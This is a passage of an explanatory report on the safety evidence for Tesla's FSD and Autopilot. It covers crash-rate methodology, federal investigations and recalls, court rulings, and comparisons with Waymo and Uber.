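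Reuters estimated the effect of this mismatch in an investigation published on May 28, 2026. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, used the airbag deployments recorded in the federal data to make a like-for-like comparison for the news agency, and two other researchers checked it. Tesla's earlier method had produced the claim that its cars went ten times as far between crashes when drivers used FSD or Autopilot. When Benedetti counted only airbag crashes on both sides, they went about three times as far. The FSD page still contained the tenfold claim.

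The same correction would raise the US average in the February table from 660,000 miles between crashes to about 2 million. FSD would then go 2.7 times as far between crashes as the average US vehicle, instead of eight times. Manually driven Teslas would do only slightly better than average, despite being much newer. This estimate is rough, and it may make the average US vehicle look safer than it is, because motorcycles and older cars have fewer airbags to deploy. Benedetti warned that his result didn't mean FSD was three times safer, since Tesla's method had other flaws.

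The US average for highways has a further weakness because it is estimated largely from Tesla drivers' crashes rather than measured on American highways. Federal sources don't divide roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla assumed that the ratio of highway to overall crash rates was the same for all US vehicles as for its own. In 2025, manually driven Teslas had major collisions on highways at about 42% of their overall rate. Applying that ratio to the national rate gives roughly 1.5 million miles per crash.

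Tesla acknowledges that its US average involves "necessary and unavoidable assumptions". It also points out that police never hear about many crashes. This is a fair point about minor crashes, but drivers are less likely to hide one that disables a car, so underreporting probably offsets only a small part of the threefold error.

Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called it misleading marketing. They also objected to Tesla's estimate that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year, which assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every US vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles. Tesla did not answer detailed questions from Reuters.

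Reuters also interviewed nine former workers who had labeled video from Tesla's cars to train the software. Seven said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, and several described it failing to stop for school buses or give way to emergency vehicles. Their accounts show that FSD made dangerous mistakes, but not how often, because nobody knows how much the cars drove without incident outside the clips the workers saw.

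No regulator appears to have checked the claims. NHTSA referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising. The FTC declined to comment. In the letter Senator Markey's office published in June, the two senators also asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's figures or requested the data behind them.

### FSD compared with other Teslas

Tesla's best reply is that readers can compare FSD with the company's own manually driven cars instead of the US average. Tesla calls this comparison "the most direct and statistically valid" one, because all the cars belong to the same fleet and report crashes in the same way. This resolves several objections. Both sets of figures use the same definition of a crash. A violent crash can destroy a car's transmitter and keep Tesla from receiving the data, whether or not FSD was on. Koopman counts such missing crashes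 as a bias in FSD's favor, which is true of the comparison with the US average but much less true of the comparison with Tesla's manually driven cars.

The European dossier has the most detailed version of this comparison. It gives crash counts and mileage on four types of road in North America from January to October 2025. Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

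| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (major through road) | 11% | 10% | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector (busy local road) | 22% | 33% | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
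| Local access | 4% | 11% | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

"Manual" here means Teslas with active safety features. Over all roads, FSD's crash rate was 61% lower than the manual rate, partly because a larger share of its miles were on highways. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual cars, its rate would have been about 48% lower. In miles per crash, the measure Tesla prefers, FSD's figure would fall from 2.5 times the manual figure to 1.9 times.

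The road mix also affects comparisons over time. The share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report, according to the newsletter Motorhead. If crash rates on each type of road stayed at their 2025 levels, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7%. Motorhead nevertheless argues that FSD has become less safe, partly because federal reports of Tesla crashes with airbag deployments have risen sharply.

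### Why 1.8 times isn't the effect of FSD

Two cars on the same type of road may still face different risks, and Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the situation is. It tells European regulators to read the comparisons as "observational associations", a much more cautious description than its advertising gives.

This matters because drivers choose when to use FSD. They may turn it off in heavy rain or confusing traffic, and Koopman cites reports that it switches itself off in sun glare. Those hard miles then count as manual driving. In the next example, FSD has no effect on safety, and every driver has 0.1 crashes per million easy miles and 0.5 per million hard miles.

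| | Easy miles | Hard miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD on | 40 million | 2 million | 5 | 0.12 |
| Driving by hand | 40 million | 18 million | 13 | 0.22 |

In this example, FSD appears to reduce crashes by 47%, almost exactly the reduction in Tesla's data after adjusting for roads. Drivers' choices about when to use FSD could therefore explain the whole difference, but the example is fairly extreme. It assumes that hard miles are five times as dangerous as other miles and that drivers switch FSD off for 90% of them.

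The cars differ too. Tesla limited the FSD figures in the dossier to cars with Hardware 4, its newer onboard computer and cameras. The manual group covered about 25 billion miles in ten months, roughly what Tesla says its entire US fleet drives by hand, so it must include many older cars, whose emergency braking may be less effective. The drivers may also differ, because FSD costs extra and those who pay for it may be more or less careful than other owners.

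The five-second window, much shorter than the 30 seconds in the federal order, could also shift crashes from FSD to the manual group. If a driver takes control seven seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual. Because FSD had only 382 major collisions in the dossier, moving 100 crashes from the manual group to FSD would raise FSD's rate by 26%, while the manual rate would hardly change. Erasing the 48% reduction would require moving about 360 crashes, nearly doubling FSD's count. That many seems unlikely, but Tesla could remove the doubt by publishing the 30-second count.

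Even a perfect comparison would measure FSD with a person supervising it, so it couldn't show how FSD would do with nobody watching.

Some of Tesla's evidence is harder to attribute to drivers' choices about where to use FSD. Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's rate of major collisions off the highway fell by about 41%, while the rate for manual driving barely changed. Over the same period, drivers used FSD for a larger share of their miles on these roads. That share would probably have fallen if drivers had just become more selective. The lower collision rate therefore suggests that the software improved or that drivers supervised it better. On highways, FSD's rate rose by 17%, which could be due to chance.

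Tesla has also begun publishing results from European customers, who first received FSD in April 2026, but these are much less settled. EVANNEX, a seller of Tesla accessories, reported that in the first figures, from the Netherlands, FSD was 3.5 times safer than manual driving. Alvarez (2026), in *Europe*, reported 5.2 times fewer collisions in July, after 65 million kilometers in five countries. EVwire reported that by late August the ratio had fallen to 4.1, after 102 million kilometers. The ratio probably changed this much within months because it is based on few crashes.

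### What insurance claims add

Insurers can compare cars that have a feature with similar cars that don't, and count every claim whether or not the feature was on. This avoids the bias that arises when drivers save FSD or Autopilot for easy miles. Insurers also don't have to determine whether the system was on five seconds before a crash.

The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of the IIHS, studied the Tesla Model S this way in 2018. According to a summary by Quality Control Systems, cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims, which pay for damage to the insured car. The institute found no statistically significant change in claims for damage to other people's property or in any of the three kinds of injury claim it examined.

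The 13% reduction is some evidence that Autopilot helped, although the owners who had it may have differed from those who didn't. The evidence would be stronger if claims for damage to other people's property had also fallen, because a car that hits others less often should cause less of that damage. The study also predates today's FSD, which drives on city streets.

Koopman reports that the IIHS considers systems like FSD to be convenience features, not safety features, which is consistent with the institute's warning that people lose attention while supervising. He adds that Teslas have unimpressive insurance records for injury and medical claims. Those records cover all driving in the cars, most of it by hand, so they are evidence against the idea that Teslas are exceptionally safe but provide little evidence about FSD.

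### A test Tesla could run

Tesla could make its comparison much stronger by publishing crashes and mileage by hour, weather, stretch of road and hardware version. Researchers could then compare crash rates with FSD on and off for the same kind of car on the same road in similar conditions. They could also compare each driver's crash rate with FSD on and off, which would remove most differences between people who use FSD and people who don't.

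An experiment would be better still. Tesla already gives owners periodic free trials of FSD. It could choose at random which owners get one, then compare all the crashes in the two groups, including those during manual driving. Random selection would spread careful drivers and easy roads evenly between the groups. A crash would count the same whether the driver took over two seconds or twenty seconds beforehand.

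The effect would look small because people given a trial of FSD would still do much of their driving by hand. If they used FSD for 20% of their miles, and it cut major collisions by 48% on those miles, their total major collisions would fall by about 10%. Detecting that reliably would take about 3 billion miles in each group. Tesla's US customers drive more than 30 billion miles a year by hand, so an experiment that included the whole fleet could produce a result in less than three months.

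## What have investigators and courts found about Autopilot and FSD?

Since 2016, federal investigators have examined why particular Teslas crashed and whether a better design would have prevented the crashes, which Tesla's averages can't show. The NTSB has studied individual Autopilot crashes in depth, and NHTSA has searched hundreds of crashes for signs of a defect. More recently, a jury in Miami and an administrative judge in California have ruled on how much responsibility Tesla bears for how people use its systems.

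### Three fatal crashes on Autopilot

In the 2016 Williston crash, a truck turned left across a Florida highway into the path of a Model S, and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). In 2019, a Model 3 hit a truck in much the same way in Delray Beach, Florida. The truck driver had slowed for a stop sign but not stopped, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

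Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its freeway lane before a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives the fullest account. The Model X was following another car when, about 5.9 seconds before impact, Autopilot began steering left into the triangle of pavement between the freeway and an exit. It no longer detected a car ahead, so it sped up from 62 mph toward the 75 mph that the driver had set. The Model X hit the crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier without braking or sounding a collision warning. The driver was probably playing a game on his phone. Another crash had wrecked the cushion 11 days earlier, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it.

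| | Williston | Mountain View | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact (limit) | 74 mph (65) | 71 mph (65) | 69 mph (55) |
| Driver's reaction | None | None | None |
| Type of road Autopilot was meant for? | No | Yes | No |
| Probable cause | Truck driver failed to yield; car driver was inattentive | Autopilot steered out of its lane; driver was distracted and relied on it too much | Truck driver failed to yield; car driver was inattentive |
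| Contributing factors | Design allowed long inattention and use against Tesla's guidance | Car monitored the driver's attention poorly | Design allowed inattention; Tesla didn't limit where Autopilot worked; NHTSA didn't check for such limits |

The NTSB attributed the Delray Beach driver's inattention to overreliance on Autopilot. The truck crossed in plain view and he did nothing, which is strong evidence that he wasn't watching the road, but there is less evidence about why. He had switched on Autopilot's steering only 9.9 seconds before the crash, and phone records show no call or text.

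### Hands on the wheel, and the wrong roads

Autopilot checked drivers' attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it detected no force for long enough, it showed a message, then chimed, and eventually stopped the car. At 69 mph, the first message came after about 25 seconds, enough time for the car to travel almost half a mile. The Delray Beach driver crashed after 7.7 seconds without detectable force on the wheel, so he saw no message.

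Earlier warnings would have solved only part of the problem, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone, or rest both hands on the wheel too lightly for the car to detect. The NTSB concluded that measuring force on the wheel was an ineffective substitute for measuring attention.

The National Transportation Safety Board also repeatedly found that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. The owner's manual limited Autosteer to highways without cross traffic, but drivers could turn it on wherever the software detected lane markings. The five miles of highway around the Delray Beach crash had 34 side roads and driveways.

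After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. The other five described what they planned to do. Tesla never officially replied, but it sent the NTSB a diagram of changes it had made to its warnings. The changes made alerts more frequent and locked drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they received too many.

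During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla defended its decision not to restrict Autopilot to certain roads. It argued that such limits don't apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", and that Autopilot was safe on any road with an attentive driver. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations, and drivers got a message to keep their hands on the wheel every time they switched it on.

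The NTSB replied that people are poor at supervising automation and become complacent, a problem it had also found in Tempe. It noted that cars could already identify the type of road they were on. Tesla's argument has some merit, because the Tesla drivers had clear instructions and both truck drivers broke the law. But the Delray Beach crash came almost three years after Williston, on the same kind of road. Tesla could probably have built a software restriction that would have kept Autopilot off in both places.

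The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to verify that carmakers built in such restrictions. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so but would act if it found a trend pointing to a defect. In 2020 the NTSB called this approach "misguided" because it meant waiting for problems to occur, and rated Tesla's and NHTSA's responses unacceptable. The NTSB's request that companies report both crashes and the miles driven with their systems on was also rejected.

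### Why NHTSA changed its view

NHTSA's own investigation of the Williston crash had found no defect. In *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the agency estimated that the truck would have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. It also asked a dozen carmakers whether they had designed their automatic emergency brakes to stop for crossing traffic, and none said they had. It accepted that the driver was responsible for choosing suitable roads.

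Eight months later, the NTSB found that Autopilot's design contributed to the same crash. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because NHTSA had mainly asked whether the system performed as designed, while the NTSB asked whether the design let drivers stop paying attention.

NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles. By the time it upgraded the investigation (EA22-002) in June 2022, it had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs. Fortune (2022) reported that the crashes killed one person and injured 15.

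By August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. The breakdown below comes from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
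| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver turned off the steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside | 489 | 16 |

Drivers could shut off Autosteer by accident because it was designed to switch off when they pulled the wheel firmly enough. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 crashes following these shutoffs that NHTSA studied in most detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the shutoff.

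In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators were able to estimate from video and data logs how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and for more than ten seconds in 19. NHTSA also examined drivers' reactions in 135 incidents and found that in 82% the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. One driver hit a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina.

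These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that did a lot of the driving. In the other cars it tested, steering assistance resumed by itself after a driver nudged the wheel. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also criticized the name "Autopilot", which it had said in 2017 was outside the scope of its investigation.

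### What the crash reviews can't measure

The review is good evidence of how these crashes happened because the same pattern appeared in every Tesla model and hardware version, and NHTSA linked it to design choices that other carmakers had avoided.

The crash review is much weaker evidence of how often Autopilot users stop watching the road. Drivers who see a hazard and brake in time don't crash, so the crashes reviewed will mostly involve inattentive drivers even if nearly everyone using the system is careful. People driving manually also hit things they should have seen, and the review can't show whether Autopilot makes this more common.

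NHTSA acknowledged that the true crash rate was uncertain. Tesla's cars usually send crash data only when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. Investigators found Autopilot crashes that the cars had not automatically reported to Tesla. NHTSA therefore based its finding on the circumstances of the crashes rather than on a comparison of crash counts.

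### Did the 2023 recall work?

On December 12, 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla on US roads. Tesla wrote that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about whether Autopilot was on.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation that April, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and said the gap had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". This was close to the NTSB's 2017 position that Tesla's warnings hadn't been enough, because the company could predict that some drivers would ignore them.

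NHTSA opened a new inquiry the same day to find out whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in updated cars, none with a reported injury. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also made related changes outside the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in the agency's tests with the cabin camera covered, the update did not change how the warnings began.

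The 20 crashes alone don't show that the recall failed. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, so 20 in the four months after the recall could be an improvement. The low count could also reflect slow reporting, since the agency was counting recent crashes. The objections to the remedy's design are more persuasive, because a safeguard that drivers can switch off will be least effective for the drivers who most need it.

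The update had reached 2,007,492 cars by the end of 2025, almost 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion about whether the update worked.

### FSD in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened its first major investigation of FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The case now covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

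FSD is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust reduces camera visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the alert gives drivers enough time to respond. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reported that the agency had identified nine incidents by March and was reviewing six more. In one of the nine, a Tesla killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023.

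Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, but NHTSA assessed that the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news article. Electrek adds that NHTSA suspects Tesla of under-reporting such crashes. The case was still active on July 2, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and it does not appear to have led to a recall.

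### Running red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation of 2.88 million cars because FSD had broken traffic laws. The agency had 58 reports, mainly of cars running red lights or driving into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes with 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle.

Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Maryland, where state officials helped NHTSA confirm that the fault was repeatable. Tesla then changed the software for that location. Elsewhere, some cars came to a full stop at a red light and then drove on. Sina points out that these cars had apparently detected the light and then made the wrong decision, and that a driver wouldn't expect a stopped car to set off.

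In the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA studied, most hazards were visible long enough for an attentive driver to act. But even an attentive driver may have too little time to react when the car they are supervising suddenly pulls out at a red light, which weakens Tesla's argument that supervision is the driver's job.

NHTSA later added railroad crossings to the investigation. In June 2025, a Tesla using FSD had driven onto the tracks in Pennsylvania. Its occupants got out before a freight train hit it.

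Reported violations had grown to about 80 by mid-2026. Dividing that count by the billions of miles driven with FSD would probably understate the violation rate, because most drivers who stop a car from running a red light have no reason to tell NHTSA. Publicity about the investigation may have prompted more complaints, so the increase is poor evidence that FSD got worse. Tesla got an extension until February 2026 to answer NHTSA's questions, saying it had to review 8,313 records by hand. In September, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage, and NHTSA had not sought a recall.

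### The crash in Katy, Texas

On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 crashed through the brick wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving assistance system was on. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, said the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, one of nearly 50 since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving suspected use of driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

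Both accounts could be true. In the version of Autopilot involved in the Mountain View crash, pressing the accelerator made the car go faster without switching the system off. If Tesla's data are right, the software didn't set the speed. The data don't show why the driver pressed the pedal or kept pressing it after the crash. NHTSA does not appear to have published any findings.

Tesla was less forthcoming about a death in Vineland, New Jersey, two months later. A Model Y crossed a grass median and hit an SUV head-on, killing its driver. Police said the Model Y's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" in a redacted report to NHTSA, which means only that the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Tesla took only days to publicize the pedal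 data that supported its case in Katy, but the public can't see comparable details from Vineland.

### The Benavides verdict

US law bars NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so juries must decide liability without them. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Model S on Autopilot had run a stop sign, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

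The driver had his foot on the accelerator while he reached for his dropped phone. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, since pressing the pedal had overridden the car's speed control, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it wasn't built for.

The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which had argued that the driver's fault excused it. The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

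The two sides also fought over the car's data. Tesla had said it didn't have the detailed recording of the moments before the crash. A specialist hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy shortly after the collision. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made a mistake and had not tried to hide anything. Even by Tesla's account, it had failed to find important evidence on its own servers. Police and federal investigators often depend on Tesla for the same kind of data, and the NTSB had been asking since 2017 for standardized records that investigators could read.

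A federal judge has since upheld the verdict. According to Sina, Tesla appeals or contests all such cases and maintains that these crashes happen mainly because drivers fail to supervise. Two other juries, both in California, sided with Tesla in 2023 in cases about different crashes that plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot.

### California's ruling on the names

In December 2025, an administrative judge ruled on a complaint by California's Department of Motor Vehicles about how Tesla advertised its systems. The judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" plainly false. The judge considered "Autopilot" less clearly wrong, but part of a pattern of deliberately vague language that misled consumers. Tesla objected that nobody had shown harm to any customer, and the judge replied that the state didn't need to show harm to police false advertising.

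The ruling called for a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California, but the state put the suspension on hold for 90 days to give Tesla time to comply. On February 17, 2026, the department announced that it wouldn't enforce the suspension, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and added "Supervised" to the name of FSD. Tesla again said that no customer had complained.

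Tesla is right that the case didn't measure harm. NHTSA had written only that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the system too much, without estimating how many drivers it affected or determining whether it caused any crashes. But the ruling weakens Tesla's defense that it warns drivers properly, because Tesla tells them to stay alert while using a product name that suggests they don't need to.

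A federal court in California has certified a class action for people who bought FSD between October 2016 and August 2024. They argue that Tesla's marketing led them to pay for a self-driving car that the company never delivered. One of them paid $8,000 for the software in 2017.

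## Can the three companies be compared with one another?

Only Waymo and Tesla have run taxis with no human driver, so nobody can compare all three companies on driverless crashes. The oldest comparisons used disengagements, the moments in testing when the automated system switches off or a human takes over. By that measure, Waymo seemed more than 400 times better than Uber in early 2018.

### Uber's 13 miles and Waymo's 5,600

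From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and disengagements each year. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take "immediate manual control", according to the California Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

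Shortly after the Tempe crash, the New York Times report *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018) compared Waymo's California figure with Uber's internal records. Waymo's cars had averaged nearly 5,600 miles in 2017 before a driver had to take over. Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per "intervention" in Arizona, where its cars had trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles.

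Waymo and Uber counted different things. In an earlier report to California, Waymo listed 124 disengagements in 636,000 miles, but noted that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. According to *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, Uber said its own count could include a car handing back control near the end of a trip.

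The number of interventions a company reports depends heavily on how it defines them, as Uber's records for one week in March 2017 show. On a loop at Arizona State University, its cars drove 449 miles and averaged 1.3 miles between interventions of any kind, or about 345 interventions. None of them was "critical", Uber's term for cases in which the system gave up control or the driver acted to prevent a likely collision. The rate also varied by road, and on Scottsdale Road, a busier route, the cars averaged only 0.67 miles between interventions.

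California's definition did not solve this problem. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found it too imprecise to produce uniform reports, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some companies left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up* (2018) described at least four disengagements that people saw in Cruise's cars but that Cruise's report omitted. In two of them, the car sat motionless, once behind a taco truck and once behind a bus.

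Uber's figures also varied. According to Mining Technology, Uber reported 2.5 interventions per mile over 26,900 miles in California in 2018, more than 30 times the rate implied by its Arizona target. Uber stopped testing in March that year, so the two figures cover roughly the same period. San Francisco's streets may explain part of the gap, but Uber probably also counted interventions differently. In the same year's reports, Waymo averaged 11,154 miles per disengagement and Apple 1.1, according to Axios' *By the numbers* (2019), a ratio of about 10,000 to 1 that can't plausibly represent a difference in safety.

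Companies can also lower their disengagement rates by testing badly. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, argued that the rates pushed companies to test in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. A company that starts testing in the rain will probably have more disengagements, even if its software is improving. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* points out that companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable. A company could lower its rate by telling them to wait longer, and an operator who never watched the road would have a very low rate until there was a crash.

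Waymo has said that the disengagement rate "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, according to Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. In February 2019, however, Waymo (2019) announced that its own rate had fallen by half.

### What Uber's figure may have signaled

Uber's struggle to meet its own target is more informative than the comparison with Waymo, because a single company can keep its definition and routes fairly constant. The target was also very low. In 2017, Bryant Walker Smith told Anand that Uber would need far better and more consistent results before it could remove safety drivers. By March 2018, its cars still needed frequent help, but Uber had already gone from two supervisors per car to one.

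Robbie Miller's warning email, sent days before the crash, is consistent with this. Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, quotes Miller as writing that the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". That rate is about 67 collisions per million miles, compared with 7.45 crashes of any severity for Waymo's driverless cars in the IIHS data. Miller probably included damage that happened while a person was driving, so the ninefold gap is only a rough indication. Neither the email nor the intervention rate could have predicted a fatal crash, but both were good reasons to supervise the cars more closely.

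### California drops the reports

California no longer requires disengagement reports. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, two months after publishing figures for more than 9 million test miles. When it announced those figures in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the DMV said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

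Companies must instead report several more specific events:

- system failures that make a test driver take over
- driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane until a person retrieves or drives them
- hard braking during tests on roads with limits of 35 mph or more.

The braking rule counts an event when the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) and brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. These thresholds leave less room for judgment than "safe operation" did, but they could still encourage a company to report fewer events by making its software slower to brake, for example with a one-second pause like Uber's.

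The most useful change for comparing companies is that they must report mileage for commercial service as well as testing. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that some provisions will take effect gradually. Once the mileage is available, outsiders should be able to calculate crash rates for every driverless service in the state. Those rates will not include Tesla's Bay Area taxis, because they use a Level 2 system.

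### A driver and software, or software alone

Tesla's crash rates for FSD (Supervised) also depend on how often its customers intervene, which Tesla doesn't publish.

| | Software errors that would cause a crash, per million miles | Errors a human corrects | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised system | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Driverless system | 1 | None | 1.0 |

The supervised system has half the crash rate, although its software makes ten times as many dangerous errors. Without the driver, its rate would rise from 0.5 to 10. A low crash rate for FSD is therefore evidence about customers driving with FSD, while Waymo's rate is evidence about a service that has to work without a driver.

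One pair of published figures uses fairly similar definitions, because Tesla and Waymo both count crashes in which their own car's airbags deploy. In the dossier Tesla compiled for European regulators, FSD had 240 such crashes in about 706 million non-highway miles, or 0.34 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05, about one-seventh of Tesla's, with nobody at the wheel to correct mistakes.

This comparison is not a proper ranking, because Tesla also counts crashes that set off other one-use restraints, and nobody has adjusted for roads or conditions. Tesla's customers drive all over North America, while Waymo's cars stay in a few cities. Slower streets don't obviously explain Waymo's advantage, though, because FSD's crash rate in Tesla's data was highest on local streets. The comparison doesn't support the idea that FSD with a supervising driver is safer than Waymo's taxis.

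### Fourteen robotaxi crashes in Austin

Tesla's robotaxis offer a closer match. In Austin they share a city with Waymo's, and the same federal reporting rules apply to both.

In early 2026, Electrek estimated that Tesla's Austin robotaxis had crashed 14 times in about 800,000 paid miles, or once every 57,000 miles. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported that this was nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, gave Tesla's figure for human drivers as one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Gioino also put the robotaxis' crash rate at eight times that of the average American, based on an estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles for the latter.

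Both comparisons use a different kind of crash on each side. The 14 robotaxi crashes include one in which a tire touched a curb at 2 mph, too gently to count as a minor collision under Tesla's definition.

The IIHS study suggests a rough correction, because its researchers counted only 22% of the crashes they reviewed as police-reportable. As an illustration, suppose the same share applied to Tesla:

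14 × 0.22 ≈ 3.1 crashes, and 3.1 ÷ 0.8 million miles ≈ 3.9 per million miles

The human rate in the IIHS study was 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Tesla's apparent disadvantage disappears. But Tesla's rate is based on only three crashes, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 11 per million miles. The robotaxis' true crash rate could have been anywhere from about a fifth of the human rate to nearly three times that rate.

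The crash narratives that Tesla released in May 2026 can be used to check the 22%. Electrek published all 17, and the first 14 match the crashes in its estimate. The table sorts those 14 using roughly the IIHS standard.

| What happened | Crashes | Would an ordinary driver report it to police? |
|---|---|---|
| A remote operator drove over a curb into a metal fence, causing a minor injury | 1 | Probably |
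| An SUV hit the Tesla from behind in a turning lane, and the safety monitor later sought medical care | 1 | Maybe |
| A city bus sideswiped the stopped Tesla | 1 | Maybe |
| The Tesla made contact with a reversing car, a trailer hitch or a parked tow truck | 3 | Probably not |
| An SUV, a pedicab or a motor scooter bumped the stopped Tesla | 3 | No |
| The Tesla touched a curb, chain or pole | 4 | No |
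| A dog ran into the Tesla and then ran away | 1 | No |

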